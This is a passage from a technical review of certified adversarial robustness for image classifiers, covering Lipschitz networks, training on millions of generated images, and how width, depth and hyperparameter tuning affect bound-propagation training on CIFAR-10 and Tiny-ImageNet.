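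Hu, Leino and colleagues argued that LiResNet underfits its training images, but they reported only test accuracy. Prach and Lampert also measured training accuracy for their own networks, and their results suggest overfitting instead. With their usual settings, the convolutional network certified 93% of its training images at radius 36/255 but only 62% of the test images.

Prach and Lampert then made the task harder by setting the loss to demand a much wider margin of √2, which is what a certificate at radius 1 requires. That radius is seven times the usual one. They trained for 3,000 epochs without augmentation, and the fully connected network certified almost all of its training images at radius 1. On test images, both networks did much worse at every radius. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck on CIFAR-10.

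They also note that fitting the images this well seems to take a great many epochs. LiResNet's standard training lasted only 800, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Prach and Lampert had leaned towards the underfitting view in their 2023 paper on N-activations, although it also contained evidence against a shortage of expressive power. The N-activation lets 1-Lipschitz networks represent functions that they cannot represent with the usual activation function. It raised certified accuracy in seven of nine combinations of layer and dataset, but never by more than 0.9 points. In the thesis, Prach gives this small gain as the reason for studying the amount of data.

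Fitting a training set is nevertheless a weak test of capacity. Béthune and colleagues gave every CIFAR-100 training image a random label, then trained a small fully connected 1-Lipschitz network with about 4 million parameters on these images. Trained with a loss that rewards wide margins, the network predicted the assigned label for 99.8% of the training images and certified 91% of them at 36/255. Its test accuracy was 1%, as expected by chance.

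Such a result is possible because images lie far apart. Two images with different labels can both have certificates at radius 36/255 if they are more than 0.28 apart, which is twice that radius. Prach and Lampert estimate that a CIFAR-10 test image is typically at a distance of 8 or 9 from its nearest training image. A network can therefore surround each training image with a safe region without learning what images of the same class have in common. Certifying most new images may need a more complex function.

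*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) explains why a piecewise linear network, whose function is made of flat pieces, may need extra capacity to certify points that are in fact robust, even if its decision boundary is already ideal. The activation functions common in Lipschitz networks produce networks of this kind. Around a corner in the boundary between two classes, the points at a fixed distance from the boundary form a curve, which the network can only approximate. A good approximation takes many pieces. In a small two-dimensional example, a network needed about 100 times the minimum capacity for the boundary before it certified nearly all the points. The example does not show how much extra capacity real images require.

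Prach and Lampert caution that their networks have enough capacity for the 50,000 images now available, but not necessarily for the whole distribution those images come from. They expect larger models to help if there are a few orders of magnitude more data. Their runs with up to a million generated images fit this expectation, since the gains from adding images eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size.

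The two views conflict less than they seem to. For the networks that Prach and Lampert tested, certified accuracy on test images is 38 points below 100%, and 31 of those points come from the gap between training and test accuracy. A larger network of the same kind could do little to close that gap by fitting the training set better. But LipNeXt and BRONet certify many more test images from the same training data, so a network's design affects how well it generalises. The results of adding dense layers to LiResNet also suggested that extra capacity is more useful with more data. The subset sweep cannot measure that effect because the networks stayed the same size.

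### One architecture, two losses

The constraints on a 1-Lipschitz network might also harm generalisation directly. These networks lack several components that help ordinary networks, such as batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training. To test this, Prach and Lampert built one 1-Lipschitz architecture and trained it with different settings of a single loss:

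loss = CrossEntropy(Softmax(s / (std(s) + t) − y), y)

Here s is the vector of class scores, std(s) is their standard deviation, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Subtracting y puts the correct class at a disadvantage, so the network has to score it clearly higher than the others.

The value of t determines whether the absolute size of that lead affects the loss. With t = 0, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so a network could shrink them all a thousandfold without changing the loss, and training does not favor wide margins. With t = 0.1, very small scores remain small after the division, so the network must spread them well beyond 0.1 to reach a low loss.

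| Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

The clean accuracy of 93.2% is close to that of their ordinary convolutional network, about 94%. Béthune and colleagues explain why a 1-Lipschitz network can be this accurate. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any predicted label. The constraint therefore limits how quickly scores can change, but the network can still draw any boundary between classes. However, the division can make the margins, and therefore the certified radii, extremely small.

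The missing components therefore do not explain why 1-Lipschitz networks fail to generalise. This architecture generalises well when its margins do not matter, and similar networks can fit their training images with wide margins. No value of t gave good results on both measures, so the experiment leaves open whether the architecture has the capacity to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust on new images.

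### Signals too faint for a robust classifier

Prach and Lampert constructed a theoretical problem in which one tiny feature reveals the label, so accurate classification is easy but robust classification needs exponentially many examples. They also used principal components to check whether CIFAR-10 contains anything similar.

Principal components are perpendicular directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first few mostly capture broad patterns of light and colour, and the last ones capture faint, fine detail. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 of them, one for each value in an image. Prach and Lampert rebuilt every training and test image from a chosen set of components, then trained two networks on the rebuilt training images. In the table, clean accuracy comes from an ordinary convolutional network and certified accuracy from a 1-Lipschitz one.

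| Components kept | Clean, test | Certified, test | Clean, training | Certified, training | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94% | 62% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| 1–512 | 91% | 61% | 100% | 89% | 98% |
| 1–16 | 43% | 31% | 99% | 64% | 72% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 86% | 35% | 100% | 65% | 74% |
| 513–3,072 | 85% | 9% | 100% | 9% | 2% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 39% | 0% | 99% | 0% | 0.02% |

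Components 513 to 3,072 hold only about 2% of the variance, but the ordinary network labeled 85% of test images correctly from these components alone. The 1-Lipschitz network certified only 9% of images from them, even in training, which is no better than giving every image the same label.

These signals are faint, by a rough calculation. Colour values in CIFAR-10 typically vary by about 0.25 around their average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so an image is typically about 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 14 from the average image. The last 2,560 components together account for a distance of about 2, or 0.04 along each direction, so an adversary allowed a perturbation of size 0.141 can overwhelm the signal in any one of them. In the last 1,024 components, two images are typically only about 0.28 apart. Two images with different labels must be at least that far apart for both to be certified, so certification using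 these components alone is almost impossible, however large the network or the dataset.

The most informative test combined the 16 strongest components with the faint ones and left out the middle ones, 17 to 512. Adding the faint components to the first 16 doubled the ordinary network's test accuracy, from 43% to 86%, but raised certified accuracy only from 31% to 35%. Restoring the middle components raised certified accuracy to 62%. Ordinary networks can thus learn from either the middle components or the faint ones, while robust networks depend on the middle ones.

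The strongest components are large enough for certificates but carry little information about the class. Without augmentation, a 1-Lipschitz network could certify 97% of its training images from the first 16 components alone, but even the ordinary network reached only 43% on test images. Prach and Lampert think this resembles their constructed problem, in which the large features are easy to memorise but hard to generalise from, while the tiny ones generalise well but are useless to a robust classifier.

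However, the faint components explain little of the gap between clean and certified accuracy. Removing them lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 3 points, and the gap between the two networks was still 30 points with components 1 to 512, against 32 with the full images. Most of the difficulty must come from components that are strong enough for some robust classification. Running the subset sweep on those components alone would show whether they are also the reason robust networks need so much data.

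## Training Lipschitz networks on millions of generated images

Prach and Lampert expected larger Lipschitz networks to help once researchers had a few orders of magnitude more data than the 50,000 real training images of CIFAR-10. More real images in the same style are hard to get. Robustness researchers used to take them from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew because some of the images were offensive. A diffusion model can generate any number of new images, but it is trained on the same 50,000. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, trained four kinds of Lipschitz network on up to 10 million generated images. Certified accuracy rose by about 2 to 5 points, and nearly all of the gain came from the first million images.

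### Ten million images for the same compute

Two of the four designs, LipConvNet with LOT layers and LiResNet, are certified at ℓ2 radius 36/255. The team trained LipConvNet at depths of 10, 20 and 40, and LiResNet in four sizes from 6 blocks of 128 channels to 18 blocks of 256. The other two, ℓ∞-dist Net and SortNet, limit how far the scores can move under an ℓ∞ change and are certified at radius 8/255. They consist mostly of fully connected layers, which take much more compute when widened, so the team kept them at one size.

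The generated images came from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The generated sets ranged from 50,000 to 10 million images, but every epoch used 50,000 images, 15,000 real and 35,000 generated. A larger set therefore added variety without adding training compute, as in Prach and Lampert's subset sweep. A 600-epoch run used 21 million generated images, counting repeats, so each image appeared 21 times if the set held 1 million and about twice if it held 10 million.

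The table shows certified accuracy for the longest runs, at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 in the last three rows and ℓ2 radius 36/255 in the others.

| Network | Epochs | Real images only | With 1 million generated | With 5 million | With 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, 10 layers | 600 | 63.81% | 67.75% | 68.00% | 68.07% |
| LOT, 20 layers | 600 | 63.63% | 68.44% | 68.66% | 68.52% |
| LOT, 40 layers | 600 | 64.39% | 68.93% | 69.05% | 69.03% |
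| LiResNet, 6 × 128 | 2,400 | 64.14% | 66.53% | 66.34% | 66.60% |
| LiResNet, 12 × 128 | 2,400 | 64.79% | 67.07% | 66.85% | 66.97% |
| LiResNet, 18 × 128 | 2,400 | 64.87% | 67.39% | 67.44% | 67.56% |
| LiResNet, 18 × 256 | 2,400 | 65.21% | 68.05% | 68.12% | 68.11% |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 1,600 | 34.00% | 37.53% | 37.20% | 37.03% |
| SortNet with dropout | 6,000 | 39.05% | 40.70% | 40.23% | 40.65% |
| SortNet without dropout | 6,000 | 36.50% | 41.76% | 41.52% | 41.78% |

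Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. SortNet's best result, 41.78%, is 6 points higher than the MTL-IBP network's at the same radius, with almost the same clean accuracy (54.75% against 54.28%). However, generated images do not help every certified method. When Altstidl and colleagues added them to MTL-IBP training, certified accuracy collapsed.

### Almost no gain beyond one million

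Going from 1 million to 10 million generated images changed certified accuracy by −0.5 to +0.3 points across the ten rows, and by 0.02 points on average. Altstidl and colleagues estimate that a different random seed or a small change in the training settings can shift the result by 0.5 to 1 point. They trained each configuration only once, because even that took about 5,000 GPU hours. Individual differences in the last three columns therefore mean little, but the lack of a common trend across the ten rows is good evidence that the extra images had little effect on these networks.

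An earlier version of the study, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), contains the same results for 1, 5 and 10 million images but a different conclusion, that 1 million "is not optimal in most scenarios". The highest score usually did come with 5 or 10 million images, but the margin was smaller than the change caused by a new random seed. The team later added sets of 50,000 to 500,000 images, which showed that scores rise at first and then flatten as the number of images grows.

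The results at the shortest training length provide little evidence about the effect of the largest set. A LOT network trained for 200 epochs uses only 7 million generated images, which leaves at least 3 million of the 10 million unused.

### Closing the generalization gap

Altstidl and colleagues attribute the plateau to the shrinking of the generalization gap, which they measure as training accuracy minus test accuracy on clean images. The more this gap shrank when they added generated images, the more certified accuracy rose. With enough images the gap mostly disappeared, so adding more could do little. The remaining errors came from the network's imperfect fit to its training data. If they are right, further gains require longer training, larger models or better algorithms.

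Training for 600 epochs instead of 200 raised the best certified accuracy with generated images from 67.58% to 69.05%. With real images alone, the 40-layer LOT network stayed at about the same accuracy (64.53% and then 64.39%). Of all the settings the team varied, the number of epochs had the most consistent effect when combined with generated data.

SortNet shows the same pattern with dropout. When the team removed dropout and trained on real images for 3,000 epochs, the generalization gap widened from 4.2 to 12.9 points and certified accuracy fell from 39.72% to 37.44%. With generated images, removing dropout raised the best result from 41.32% to 41.71%. The generated images reduced overfitting enough that the network could use its full capacity without dropout.

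Generated images improved the two best networks in different ways. In the 40-layer LOT network, clean and certified accuracy both rose by almost 5 points, leaving the gap between them at about 12 points. In SortNet without dropout, clean accuracy stayed at about 55% while the certified radii grew, so the gap narrowed from 18 to 13 points. Even with LOT, most of the new certificates were for images that the network trained without generated images had already classified correctly. The best LOT network trained with generated images gained correct certificates on 698 test images and lost them on 246, compared with the best one trained without them. The latter had classified 573 of the 698 correctly, but with too small a margin to certify.

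### The contrast with adversarial training

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues showed in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) that generated images help adversarial training. They trained a generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 real images, used the classifier to label the generated images, then trained a robust network on the mixture. This network reached 66.10% empirical robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The previous best was 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with extra real ones, so generated images helped about as much as extra real ones.

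Going from 1 million to 100 million generated images added another 2.65 and 2.52 points for two of their networks, as Altstidl and colleagues point out. That is about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. Altstidl and colleagues tested only one tenfold increase beyond a million, and the seven ℓ2 networks in the table gained an average of 0.1 points from it. The difference is probably real, but the two ranges are not the same length, and the networks, norms and training methods also differ.

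Altstidl and colleagues suggest that the contrast may come from a theorem by Béthune and colleagues, who proved that the training loss of 1-Lipschitz classifiers approaches their test loss as the training set grows. The theorem gives no rate for this convergence, so it cannot explain why the gains ended near 1 million images rather than 100,000 or a billion. It also assumes that the training and test images come from the same distribution. As generated images are added, the training loss approaches the loss on new generated images, which may differ from the loss on real photographs.

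They also found that their certified networks lost much less accuracy than earlier adversarially trained networks when the share of generated images rose far above 70%. Training the certified networks only on generated images gave better results than training them only on real ones. But not all adversarial training loses much accuracy with a high share of generated images. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer lost only 0.2 points when trained without real images.

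### Later networks with much higher scores

Three later designs have far exceeded 69%: CHORD LiResNet (Hu, Leino and colleagues), BRONet (Lai and colleagues) and LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson). All figures below are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Certified, real images only | Clean, with generated images | Certified, with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
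| LOT, 40 layers | not reported | 64.4% | 81.4% | 69.1% |
| LiResNet, 12 × 512 | not reported | 66.9% | 82.1% | 70.0% |
| CHORD LiResNet | 83 million | 69.2% | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 70.6% | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 73.2% | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | not reported | 92.7% | 81.7% |

These results rule out a general ceiling near 69% for networks trained on generated images. They do not contradict the claim about saturation, because none of the three teams reports how results change with the number of images. Lai and colleagues put the CIFAR-10 set at 4 million images after filtering, while Prach and Lampert put the set used for CHORD LiResNet at 1 million. Either number is within the range that Altstidl and colleagues tested. The improvement came from better networks and training, as they had predicted.

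In Lai and colleagues' comparison of layer types, the network with LOT layers reached 76.4%, about 7 points higher than the LipConvNet with 40 LOT layers, so the LOT layers were not the main obstacle.

Generated images added 6 to 9 points to CHORD LiResNet, BRONet and the smaller LipNeXt, more than any network gained in the earlier study. They helped even more at larger radii, raising BRONet from 42.5% to 54.5% at 108/255. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 real training images per class, CHORD LiResNet rose from 39.0% to 50.1%.

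Brau and colleagues write in their review that certified accuracy improves monotonically with the number of generated samples, by up to 8 points. These later results show gains of that size, but they only compare training with and without generated images. When Altstidl and colleagues varied the number, accuracy fell about as often as it rose between 1 and 10 million images.

Results from the largest LipNeXt suggest that extra capacity is more useful when data is plentiful. With generated images, doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters added 2.5 points. With real images alone, going from 64 to 256 million added only 1.0 point per doubling. However, these are single runs at different sizes, and the CIFAR-100 results look odd. On CIFAR-100, doubling from 256 to 512 million added 4.0 points at 36/255 but only 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 0.7 points at 72/255. No other network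 in that comparison has accuracy that falls so unevenly from one radius to the next.

### Outside information in the image filter

Hu, Leino and colleagues used a separate classifier to filter the images their diffusion model generated, discarding the 20% whose intended label received the lowest probability. The classifier had been trained on 940 million other images before they adapted its last layer to CIFAR-10. Filtering therefore added outside information, so their result does not show what is achievable with the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images alone. The same applies to LipNeXt, which was trained on the images they released, and probably to BRONet, for which Lai and colleagues also used filtered images from earlier work.

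The measured effect of the filter was small on CIFAR-10. Hu, Leino and colleagues changed one part of the data pipeline at a time:

| Generator | Filter | Real to generated images in each batch | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | no | 1:1 | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Older model | yes | 1:1 | 75.9% | 47.6% |
| Newer model | no | 1:1 | 76.1% | 47.3% |
| Newer model | yes | 1:1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
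| Newer model | yes | 1:2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| Newer model | yes | 1:3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Newer model | yes | generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |
| None | none | real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |

Filtering added 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and a little over 1 point on CIFAR-100, where generated images more often fail to match their labels. Raising the share of generated images from half to three quarters added 1.6 points on both datasets. The filter might matter more at the higher share, but it was tested only with equal numbers of real and generated images.

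They also give a different reason why generated images help. In their view, a Lipschitz network uses much of its limited capacity to memorise photographs that are unusual or close to the boundary between classes. Generated images are easier to classify on average, so mixing them in leaves the network more capacity to learn a robust boundary. As evidence, they report that training accuracy rises faster on generated images.

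In Altstidl and colleagues' sweep, accuracy kept rising until the generated set reached about a million images. If generated images helped only because they are easier, 50,000 should help about as much as a million, since both sets are equally easy. Variety therefore mattered too, and the two effects could well occur together.

### Reconciling the plateau with the trend for real images

Adding a million generated images to the original 50,000 improved the LOT networks by only 4 to 5 points. In Prach and Lampert's subset sweep, each doubling of the real data added about 5 points. At that rate, the million extra images, which amount to more than four doublings, would have added about 22 points.

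One possible reason is that the new images contain little new information. The generator was trained on the same 50,000 photographs, so it can recombine and vary what they show but has no other source of information about horses or trucks. This fits Gowal and colleagues' analysis, which shows that a network of limited capacity performs as well when trained on generated images as on real ones if the labels are accurate and the generator reproduces the true distribution exactly. If the generator's distribution differs from the true one, drawing more images does not correct the difference. In the scaling law for adversarial training, image quality also determines the floor that the loss approaches as the amount of data grows.

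The other possible cause of the plateau is model size, and a second sweep by Prach and Lampert helps distinguish the two. They trained on sets of up to 1 million generated images, for 3,000 epochs regardless of the set's size. Compute therefore grew with the data, unlike in Altstidl and colleagues' design, and the longest run processed about 3 billion images, counting repeats. Certified accuracy kept rising beyond 50,000 images, but the gains eventually shrank for both of their fixed-size 1-Lipschitz networks. Too little training is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the plateau.

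Randomized smoothing, which uses an unconstrained network, kept improving well in estimated robust accuracy with the same images. The generated set evidently still contained useful information that the 1-Lipschitz networks did not use. Prach and Lampert mention lower image quality as a partial explanation, but the smoothing result, though only an estimate, suggests that the 1-Lipschitz networks limited accuracy more than image quality did, at least up to a million images.

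The networks in Altstidl and colleagues' study were small by later standards. Their largest LiResNet had 18 blocks of 256 channels and no large dense layers at the end. Its blocks held little more than a third as many weights as those of the 12 × 512 version. The plateau at 1 million images may therefore be specific to networks of about that size. Training the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt on 1, 10 and 100 million images from one generator would test this directly, but no one appears to have published that experiment.

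### Whether larger networks overfit

Larger LipNeXt networks lost certified accuracy when trained on real images alone, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attributed to robust overfitting. Altstidl and colleagues, however, conclude that robust overfitting is not a problem for the certified methods they tested.

The two teams measured different things. Altstidl and colleagues compared the best epoch of each run with the last one, to see whether certified accuracy declined late in training. The decline was always below 0.5 points, with or without generated images. Such late declines are common in adversarial training, where generated data reduces them. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson compared finished networks of different sizes, with hundreds of millions of parameters. A network that remains stable throughout training can still generalise worse than a smaller one.

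Altstidl and colleagues' own results also show signs of overfitting to the real images. SortNet had a generalization gap of 12.9 points, and doubling its training on real images from 3,000 to 6,000 epochs lowered certified accuracy by 0.7 points with dropout and 0.9 without it. However, a change of seed could produce differences the size of those two drops.

The teams agree that adding generated images helps larger models. With real images alone, enlarging LipNeXt lowered certified accuracy at radii of 72/255 and 108/255. With generated images, the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt beat the 256-million-parameter one at all three test radii, by 2.5 points at 36/255, 0.6 at 72/255 and 0.9 at 108/255.

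## Width, depth, data and compute in bound-propagation training

Networks trained with bound propagation have stayed small. Researchers usually test new methods on one seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, which has about 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10. The largest LipNeXt is more than a hundred times that size. The few studies that vary the size of CNN7 found small gains from width and none from depth beyond seven layers. Better training settings have often raised certified accuracy more than larger networks have. The one sweep over generated images ended in collapse, probably because of a fault in the setup. All radii below are ℓ∞.

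### How layers and neurons loosen the bounds

The limits that interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps for each unit can be written as a centre and a radius. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the radii change by

δ_out = |W| · δ_in

where |W| is the same matrix without its minus signs. Suppose two inputs can each move by 0.1, and the first layer computes their sum and their difference:

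h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ and h₂ can each move by 0.2. If a second layer again takes the sum and the difference, interval arithmetic gives each output a radius of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. But h₁ + h₂ is 2x₁, which can move by only 0.2, so the bound is twice as wide as necessary. After two more layers of the same kind, the interval radius is 1.6, four times as large as the true radius of 0.4.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines the tightness of the bounds as the true radius divided by the interval radius. In the example, tightness is 0.5 after two layers and 0.25 after four. The paper also derives how tightness depends on size in linear networks with random weights. The contributions of n hidden neurons have random signs and partly cancel, so the true radius grows roughly with √n, while the interval radius grows with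 n. With 500 neurons, tightness is 0.056, so the interval is about 18 times too wide. These factors multiply across layers, so tightness falls exponentially with depth. Untrained ReLU networks followed the same pattern.

Training against interval bounds has to tighten them, which pushes the weights towards sign patterns in which contributions add up instead of cancelling. These patterns limit what the network can represent, which helps explain why certified training lowers clean accuracy. A larger network has more capacity but also starts with looser bounds, and depth loosens them much faster than width does.

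### Width helps a little, and depth stops helping

Mao and colleagues varied depth and width separately on CIFAR-10, using plain IBP training. In the depth sweep, they trained networks with 3 to 13 layers at radius 2/255, and certified accuracy peaked at seven layers. In the width sweep, they varied CNN7 from half to 16 times its standard width, and certified accuracy kept rising, but by smaller amounts. Both sweeps measured accuracy on the training images, using interval bounds alone, so they show how well each network could fit its training data under IBP training, but not how it would perform on new images.

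On test images, the group compared CNN7 at its standard width with a version that had twice as many convolutional channels, using three training methods. IBP trains on the full interval bounds. SABR propagates only a small box around an adversarial example, which gives tighter but incomplete bounds during training. IBP-R mainly trains on adversarial examples and uses interval bounds as a mild penalty. The table lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

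| Dataset and radius | Method | Standard width | Double width | Change in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93 / 55.85 | 68.06 / 56.18 | +0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43 / 60.87 | 80.46 / 62.03 | +1.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 79.89 / 63.28 | +0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35 / 34.17 | 47.83 / 33.98 | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 50.78 / 34.12 | 51.56 / 34.95 | +0.83 |
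| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33 / 19.46 | 25.40 / 19.92 | +0.46 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.63 / 21.21 | 28.97 / 21.36 | +0.15 |

Doubling the width added about half a point on average. Plain IBP at 8/255 got slightly worse, although the paper's text describes an improvement in all settings. Going from half to standard width on Tiny-ImageNet added about 0.7 points with either method, so the gains were already shrinking there. On MNIST, where CNN7 certifies over 93% of the digits even at radius 0.3, quadrupling the width added less than half a point.

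Most of these changes are no larger than the variation between random seeds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, trained each network with three seeds and found standard deviations of up to about 0.5 points. However, the wider network did better in 12 of the 13 comparisons in the width study, which suggests that width has a small but real benefit.

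For each doubling of parameters, widening CNN7 appears to help about as much as widening a Lipschitz network. Most of CNN7's weights connect its last convolution to a dense layer of fixed size, so doubling its width roughly doubles the parameter count, to about 35 million. Widening LiResNet on CIFAR-10 added 0.3 to 0.5 points for each doubling of the weights in its blocks, although at a different norm and radius.

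Width matters far more in a network that is too small for its task. When Mao and colleagues widened a fully connected network with six hidden layers from 100 to 400 neurons per layer, certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.1 rose from 67.7% to 79.9%, about 6 points per doubling. The widest version was still far below CNN7's 98.1%.

The radius may also affect how much width can help. On a smaller convolutional network, SABR training produced a tightness of 0.18 at 2/255 and 0.95 at 8/255. At the larger radius, the weights are close to the sign patterns that make interval bounds exact, so extra neurons may add little freedom. The width results are too few and noisy to confirm this. SABR gained more from width at 8/255 than at 2/255, while plain IBP gained less. Neither study tested depth at 8/255.

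It is also unclear whether each network in the width comparison had good settings for its size. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues ran a separate automated search for each of five architectures: CNN7, narrower and wider versions of it, and networks with five and nine layers. For each training method, they then selected the networks that no other network beat on both clean and certified accuracy. The wide CNN7 did very well across the range. But with SABR, more than half of the selected networks had the standard width, particularly those with higher certified accuracy. A few five-layer networks were also selected, and the paper mentions none with nine layers. Verification was limited to 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks. Even so, the advantage of width is less clear when each size is tuned separately.

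Widening a model also does little to narrow the gap between its clean and certified accuracy. In three of the five CIFAR-10 comparisons above, the gap changed by about 0.2 points or less. It grew by 0.7 points with plain IBP at 8/255 and by 0.9 with IBP-R.

### Tuning has mattered more than size

Certified training has many settings, including the weight of the interval loss, the training radius and how quickly training moves from ordinary to certified loss. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training runs for each method and radius, using a search algorithm to choose settings that gave good combinations of clean and certified accuracy. They kept CNN7 at its standard size. The table compares some of their results with those in *CTBENCH*, which had already tuned the same methods systematically. CROWN-IBP is a variant of IBP with somewhat tighter bounds. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified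 accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Method | *CTBENCH* | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
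| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.6 / 21.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

New settings changed the results most for SABR on Tiny-ImageNet, adding 6.5 points of certified accuracy and 11.5 points of clean accuracy. Doubling the width in the earlier study had added 0.15 and 0.34 points. For MTL-IBP on the same dataset, the most important changes were a larger training radius and a smaller weight on the interval loss. Plain IBP and CROWN-IBP did better when they were trained longer on the ordinary loss before moving to the certified one, a step that recent work had dropped.

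At 8/255, the search raised clean accuracy for three of the four methods but barely changed the highest certified accuracy. All four methods, including plain IBP, the oldest, reached certified accuracies of about 34% to 35%, and a 2021 version of plain IBP had already reached 34.97%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled, and their results support this for CNN7.

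Nearly all published figures in this field are also somewhat too high, because researchers usually choose their settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used a validation set instead, their networks did worse on the test images at both CIFAR-10 radii. Some of the decline may come from having less training data, since the validation set took a fifth of the training images.

The newest training method, AD-CERT, also keeps network size fixed. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a CNN7 adversarially and use it as a teacher. A second CNN7 then learns to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, while an IBP loss keeps its bounds tight. AD-CERT certified 65.08% of CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. Across CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, it beat the best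 earlier ReLU networks in the paper's comparison by 0.37 points on average, less than the variation that Kaulen and colleagues observed between seeds.

On Tiny-ImageNet, AD-CERT certified 28.19%, below the 30.67% that Kaulen and colleagues reached by retuning MTL-IBP. Differences between implementations can be larger. When Melis and colleagues retrained a competing method, CC-DIST, in their own setup, it certified 59.80% at 2/255, compared with 64.60% in its original paper. They acknowledge that more tuning could reduce the difference.

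The table lists the highest certified accuracies for ordinary ReLU networks in these two 2026 papers, alongside results for SortNet, the ℓ∞ Lipschitz network, which was trained without generated images.

| Dataset and radius | Best ReLU network | Clean | Certified | SortNet certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 40.39% |
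| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% | 18.18% |

Bound propagation is clearly ahead at small radii, and SortNet is ahead at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, bound propagation still trails standard networks by about 35 points at 2/255, and SortNet trails them by about 60 points at 8/255.

### Why generated images appeared to destroy certification

SortNet gained up to 5 points at 8/255 when Altstidl and colleagues added generated images. In an appendix, Altstidl and colleagues repeated the experiment with MTL-IBP, and the results were completely different. The table shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, when adversarial and interval losses had equal weight. An asterisk marks figures based on only part of the test set, because verification did not finish within 24 hours. (The published caption has the two measures the wrong way round, since certified accuracy cannot exceed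 clean accuracy.)

| Generated images | 260 epochs | 520 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.69 / 35.08 | 54.68 / 35.95 |
| 50,000 | 55.46 / 34.14 | 55.64 / 34.74 |
| 100,000 | 57.70 / 32.04 | 55.88 / 34.57 |
| 200,000 | 66.04* / 21.07* | 57.34 / 33.05 |
| 500,000 | 79.31* / 0.34* | 68.63* / 17.57* |
| 1 million | run failed | 79.10* / 0.54* |
| 5 million | 94.60 / 0.00 | 94.60* / 0.00* |
| 10 million | 94.82 / 0.00 | 95.09 / 0.00 |

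Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP "cannot benefit from additional generated data". A smaller weight on the interval loss did not help either. But the networks with the most data reached a clean accuracy of 95%, which suggests that they were no longer being trained for robustness at all.

Both the adversarial and interval halves of the loss seem to have stopped working at the intended radius. A simple attack quickly found adversarial examples for the networks with zero certified accuracy. If the extra images had only weakened the interval loss, those networks should have resisted attacks but been hard to certify. For comparison, the adversarially trained network of the same architecture in *CTBENCH* had a clean accuracy of 78.71%, and even Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network reached only 93.68%.

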